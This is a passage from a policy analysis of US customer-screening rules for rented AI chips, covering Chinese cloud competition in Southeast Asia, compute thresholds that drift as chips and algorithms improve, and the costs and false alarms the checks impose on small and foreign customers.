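Some customers will move to providers that no American seller supplies. Chinese cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, describes the same push across emerging markets. If such a cloud runs on Huawei chips, no American server maker will ask it for a list of tenants. It could also attract ordinary Thai or Indonesian companies that would rather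 not send their shareholder registers to an American supplier.

In the short run, the option of switching to Chinese chips probably reduces the benefit of the checks but doesn't eliminate it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chipmakers had produced chips with the advertised performance of about 904,000 H100s, but doubts that they deliver all of it. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also seems to limit how many chips they can make. A company that loses 10,000 rented B200s can't simply order the same computing power from Huawei the next month. The shortage may ease in 2027 and 2028, and after that, customers who leave American chips may be much harder to win back.

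### Thresholds that age

The 12 million TPP threshold will become outdated as chips and algorithms improve, just like the training threshold that Egan and Heim proposed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese game studio that rents 64 H100s today uses about 1 million TPP. If its use grew at the same pace as the market, it would use almost 16 million in three years. The data center would then need a license to serve the studio, even though the studio was no more important than before.

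Better algorithms create the opposite problem. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, 12 million TPP could train a model three years from now that needs 96 million today. A tenant just below the threshold could then train models that would have required a license when BIS set it.

No automatic formula can determine which effect matters more, so BIS would have to review the threshold against what tenants near it can train. It should also interpret its statistics carefully, since the number of customers above a fixed threshold will rise every year even if nobody new is trying to evade the rules.

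### What honest customers pay

A $1,500 check adds 30 percent to the cost of a $5,000 rental but almost nothing to the cost of a $35 million order. The checks will therefore burden small customers most, unless the rules exempt small rentals. Small providers have a similar problem, because every provider has to write procedures and train staff, whether it has 40 customers or 40,000.

Foreign customers are also likely to get more than their share of false alarms, because names transliterated from Chinese or Arabic match sanctions lists by accident more often and some countries' registers are harder to search. In the example with 200 false alarms, the overall error rate is 2 percent. If 1,000 of the honest customers had foreign holding companies and accounted for 120 of those false alarms, their error rate would be 12 percent and everyone else's would be below 1 percent.

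Providers already have the data and could report how long customers wait for a decision, how many are refused, and how many give up halfway, broken down by country and order size. A count of wrongly refused customers would miss those who give up before a decision, such as a hospital group in Jakarta that waits six weeks for approval and then rents from a Chinese cloud.
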